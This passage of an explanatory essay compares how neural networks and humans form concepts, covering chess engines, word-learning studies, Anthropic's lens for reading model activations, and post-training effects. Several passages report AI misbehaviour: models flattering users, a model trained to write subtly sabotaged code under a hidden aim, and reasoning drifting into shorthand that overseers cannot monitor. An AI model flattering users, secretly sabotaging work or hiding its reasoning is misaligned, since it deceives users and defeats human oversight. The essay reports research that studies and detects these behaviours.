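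Cannell compares neural networks to the parts of the brain that learn. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes accepts much of this comparison for the cortex, but thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many small components that genes specify directly and that supply innate drives, such as avoiding pain and wanting sweet food. Cannell thinks these drives are simpler than Byrnes does, though both accept that a full description might take thousands of lines of code. Neither view gives reason to expect these drives in a language model, so a model could closely resemble the cortex and still lack many human desires and fears.

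### A new kind of entity

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a mind need not be either human-like or mechanical. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they expect "a new kind of entity" that is much more likely to be indifferent to people than to hate them.

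Their main example is also from chess. In 1989, world champion Garry Kasparov said that no machine would ever beat him. In 1996, IBM's computer Deep Blue played a pawn sacrifice against him that he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". He had thought a computer would never make such a sacrifice, because its benefit was the long-term weakness of his pawns. Deep Blue found the move by searching a huge number of positions and scoring them with a fairly simple formula. It won the game. Kasparov won that match but lost the rematch a year later.

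This is good evidence that a human-like move doesn't require a human-like mechanism. It is weak evidence about networks that learn, because people wrote Deep Blue's search and evaluation. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a footnote that the neural networks in modern chess programs probably have something like Kasparov's sense of loose pawns, but add that nobody knows for sure. The AlphaZero probes give this guess only mixed support, because some pawn concepts were among those the probes failed to detect.

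Finding human concepts in a model wouldn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a sufficiently capable AI to know exactly what its operators mean but worry that it won't care. Their disagreement with Cannell is therefore narrower than it first appears, since he denies that alien thoughts will make AI dangerous and they think the danger lies in its aims. Deep Blue and AlphaZero can't settle whether an AI's aims will be dangerous, because people chose the aims of both.

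### Strange intelligence

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), is more about what AI can and can't do. A "strange intelligence" combines superhuman ability in some tasks with failures few people would make, sometimes within the same field. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a system outwardly familiar if it acts like us and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms.

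Most of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's evidence comes from pictures that researchers have altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough that an image-recognition network mislabels them. They cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that networks respond consistently to features of such pictures that people can't see. On this reading, the network is responding reasonably but "using an alien reasoning process", and its errors are no more proof of stupidity than people's optical illusions are. Some critics conclude instead that the network has learned nothing real.

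KataGo's blind spot fits their description better than the pictures do, because the encircled stones are in plain view and an amateur can still judge them correctly. But neither example involves a system that learned from human text. Chilson and Schwitzgebel do mention that chatbots far exceed people in some ways but struggle with simple tasks such as counting. This pattern of abilities is unfamiliar, but we can't infer from it what concepts the chatbots use when they succeed.

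They also call AI the strangest intelligence we have encountered, stranger than an octopus, which at least has to find food and a mate. But a language model, unlike an octopus, has learned from novels and other human writing. Which of the two is stranger depends on how much weight one gives to bodies and to language. Their main argument is that intelligence can't be reduced to a single scale, and the same is probably true of strangeness.

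### Different pressures

In *The space of minds*, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, tries to explain where the strangeness comes from by comparing the pressures that shaped animals with those that shape language models. He describes the models as "shaped a lot less by biological evolution and a lot more by commercial evolution". Evolution selected animals for survival in a dangerous world, often among others of their kind, where one serious failure could kill them. Language models learn mainly by imitating human text. Developers then train them to earn rewards on collections of problems, and companies select the versions that keep users coming back.

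Karpathy uses this to explain why a model that depends on users' approval tends to flatter them. He also uses it to explain why a model may fail at odd tasks, such as counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", since failing at them was never fatal. These are illustrations, and his essay reports no measurements. Other causes are possible. For example, language models receive text in chunks that often contain several letters, which would make counting letters hard whatever the pressure.

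His account is still useful because researchers can test it. If imitating text makes models human-like and the later pressures don't, a model should be most human-like right after pre-training and become less so during post-training. But if Cannell is right that good learners converge anyway, post-training should change this less.

### Do language models learn words as children do?

Language allows a better comparison than chess does of the order in which people and neural networks learn. Wordbank, a public database, contains parents' reports of which words their children say at each age. Researchers define a word's age of acquisition as the first month of age at which at least half of the children say it.

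Researchers judge when a language model has learned a word by following its predictions during training. The usual measure is surprisal, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives a word in a place where it occurs. If a model gives "ball" a probability of 1/8 after "throw the", the surprisal is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. In *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025) used surprisal and eight other measures, some of which also reflect whether the model avoids a word where it doesn't belong. They counted a word as learned when the word's score stopped changing much.

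The team trained small GPT-2-type language models from scratch on three collections of text. The smallest contained 29 million words or word pieces of speech to young children, and the largest about 600 million words from books, Wikipedia and film subtitles. They then compared the order in which the models learned 305 common words with the order in which children learn them. The correlation stayed between -0.31 and 0.31 on every measure and collection, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

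Different things make a word easy for the two kinds of learner. These figures show how much of the variation in the time of learning each property explains by itself, for models trained on the largest collection and scored by ordinary surprisal:

| Property of the word | Children | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| How often it occurs | 0.4% | 61.4% |
| How concrete it is | 26% | 29.8% |

The second row doesn't show that the effects run in opposite directions for children and models. Children tend to learn concrete words early, while the models do better with abstract ones. The models learn frequent words first, including grammatical words such as "the" and "of". For children, frequency has almost no effect by itself, but it helps a little after accounting for the other properties.

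*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) used a stricter test and found that a model's order of learning didn't help to predict children's ages of acquisition once each word's frequency, concreteness and grammatical class were known. The study also used vocabulary reports for 20 children and models trained on each child's own language environment. These models had a small advantage in telling the words a child could say from those the child couldn't, but word frequency alone did slightly better. Controlling for frequency reversed the models' advantage.

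Children also speed up in a way that models don't. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted growth curves to the vocabularies of 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word are

odds = *C* × *t*<sup>κ</sup>

Here *t* is the child's age, *C* depends on the child and the word, and κ measures acceleration. If κ is 1, each month of hearing language counts as much as the last. Suppose a child has a 10% chance of saying some word at 18 months. The chance at 24 months would be 13% if κ were 1 and about 72% if κ were 11. Frank's estimates of κ for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3.

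Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. When he measured how fast the models learned individual words as their training data grew, the equivalent of κ stayed near 1. Since the words came from real conversations with children, the difference between models and children can't simply be that models learn from encyclopedias. He suggests that children's memory and processing speed improve with age, and that they use the language they already know to learn more.

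But the models learned only from text. A child hears "ball" while looking at one, and can ask for it and throw it. Children also go through a stage of saying one word at a time, when "ball" is much more useful than "the", so the reports partly reflect what children choose to say. Ficarra and colleagues mention other research in which models that learn from pictures as well as text developed in a more human-like order. So the mismatch may come as much from what the learners experience as from how they learn.

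Ficarra and colleagues note that researchers have tracked how models learn syntax, but that the corresponding data for children are more limited. They list a 2023 study by Evanson and colleagues among those that found specific differences between how people and models learn language.

For words, then, the first step of the argument fails in the small models that researchers have tested. This only slightly weakens the conclusion, because a model can learn "the" before "ball" and still end up with a representation of balls that people recognise.

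### Reading the words inside a model

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported some of the best evidence so far that people can recognise what a large language model is representing. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Their method, the Jacobian lens, resembles the logit lens that Sandmann and colleagues adapted for Leela, which reads a middle layer as if it were the last one. Layers can represent the same thing in different ways, however, so the new method first translates between them:

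lens(**h**) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J***h**))

The list **h** contains a layer's activations at one point in the text. *J* is a table of how a small change in those activations changes the last layer's activations at that point and later ones, averaged over 1,000 texts. The remaining steps are the ones the model normally uses to turn its last activations into word probabilities. Norm rescales the activations, *W* converts them into a score for each word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a list of words that the activations tend to promote. Averaging separates an activation's general effect on the model's output from its effect in one particular text.

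Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a model completing the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Partway through the layers, the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, they replaced the "France" pattern with the one for "China" while the model answered questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. All four answers changed to the correct ones for China, so four different computations must have used the same representation.

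These experiments show that the model uses the information, which the AlphaZero probes could not show. They also show that it doesn't use it for everything. With a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" made the model name French as the language and give Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an example of an author. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When the researchers removed the most active of these patterns throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently and recalled facts, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

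Gurnee and colleagues compare the patterns to the "global workspace" described by a theory in neuroscience. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and a person becomes aware of information when it enters a small shared space that the other processes can use. The team found similar functions in the model, but not the same structure. Signals pass back and forth between regions in the brain, whereas they pass through the model's layers once for each word. The workspace existed before post-training, so it probably comes from learning to predict human text.

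The method also partly answers whether people can find a harmful aim inside a network before it shows in behaviour, which the chess studies left open. Anthropic's researchers examined a model that colleagues had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. Even on ordinary coding requests, where the model's answers looked unremarkable, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" as it began to respond. The lens showed no such words in an unmodified model. However, the researchers already knew that the model had a hidden aim. It would be harder to notice such words among thousands of innocent ones in a model that nobody suspected.

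A language model's vocabulary gives the lens a ready-made list of concepts, which AlphaZero doesn't have. That is a great advantage, but as with the chess probes, it limits the search to concepts that people have words for. The basic lens is also limited to single vocabulary items, and most of its output is meaningless in about the first third of the layers. Anthropic says the workspace accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. The rest could contain ordinary knowledge of grammar, concepts that people lack, or both.

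Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) says the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Back towards AlphaZero?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, one kind of post-training, resembles AlphaZero's training more than it resembles learning from text. A model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions. It gets a reward for a correct answer, as AlphaZero did for a win, and training makes whatever led to that answer more likely.

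*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) explains how this could make the written reasoning drift away from ordinary human language. A model that learns by imitating worked solutions is penalized for every word of reasoning that departs from human usage. When only the final answer counts, reasoning in clear English and reasoning in a private shorthand earn the same reward if both lead to that answer. The reasoning must still help the model, but people needn't be able to understand it. The study reports that leading models increasingly use non-standard language, which is occasionally illegible, and gives an example in which the meaning of the model's terms changed as well as its style. A change in meaning is more dangerous than a change in style because a reader may not notice that a familiar word means something new.

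Still, the model doesn't start from random weights, and developers often add a penalty that keeps it close to where it started. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model as it was before, and β sets the size of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities have moved. If π₀ gave two words 50% each and π gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37, and if nothing has changed it is 0. AlphaZero had no human-trained π₀ to stay close to.

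The penalty may explain a reassuring result in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026). The study located directions in models' activations for concepts that matter to safe behaviour, then measured how training on new tasks moved them. Training models to imitate example answers shifted some of the concepts, but reinforcement training tended to preserve the models' behaviour and the distances between the concepts.

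*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) compared models' concepts, mostly of everyday objects, with people's. In three families of models, training on example answers and on people's preferences between answers brought the concepts closer to human ones, while reinforcement training had a smaller effect. This counts against the simple prediction from Karpathy's account that models become less human-like in every way after pre-training. But only a few models were available at each stage. Also, concepts such as "candelabra" have little to do with solving mathematics problems, so reinforcement training on those problems would not be expected to change them much.

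Tests of behaviour give a different result. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) tested how well models predict what people do. Post-trained models did worse than their pre-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, on a standardised scale where 0.2 conventionally counts as small. In successive generations of Qwen, a family of Chinese models, the pre-trained versions became better at predicting people, but the gap between them and the instruction-following versions widened.

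These results are compatible, because a model can keep human concepts while its choices become less human. They partly support Karpathy on behaviour and Cannell on concepts. They don't isolate reinforcement training as the cause of the change in behaviour, since instruction-following models show nearly as large a gap as reasoning models.

AlphaGo may be a better precedent for language models than AlphaZero because, like them, it started from human examples. Experts called the games of a later version of AlphaGo alien. That version had played against itself on a scale that may far exceed the reinforcement training in these studies, so the small changes the studies found in models' concepts don't reliably show what much longer training would do. Researchers could find out by training a language model for much longer with β set to zero and testing its concepts at regular checkpoints, as McGrath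 and colleagues did with AlphaZero.
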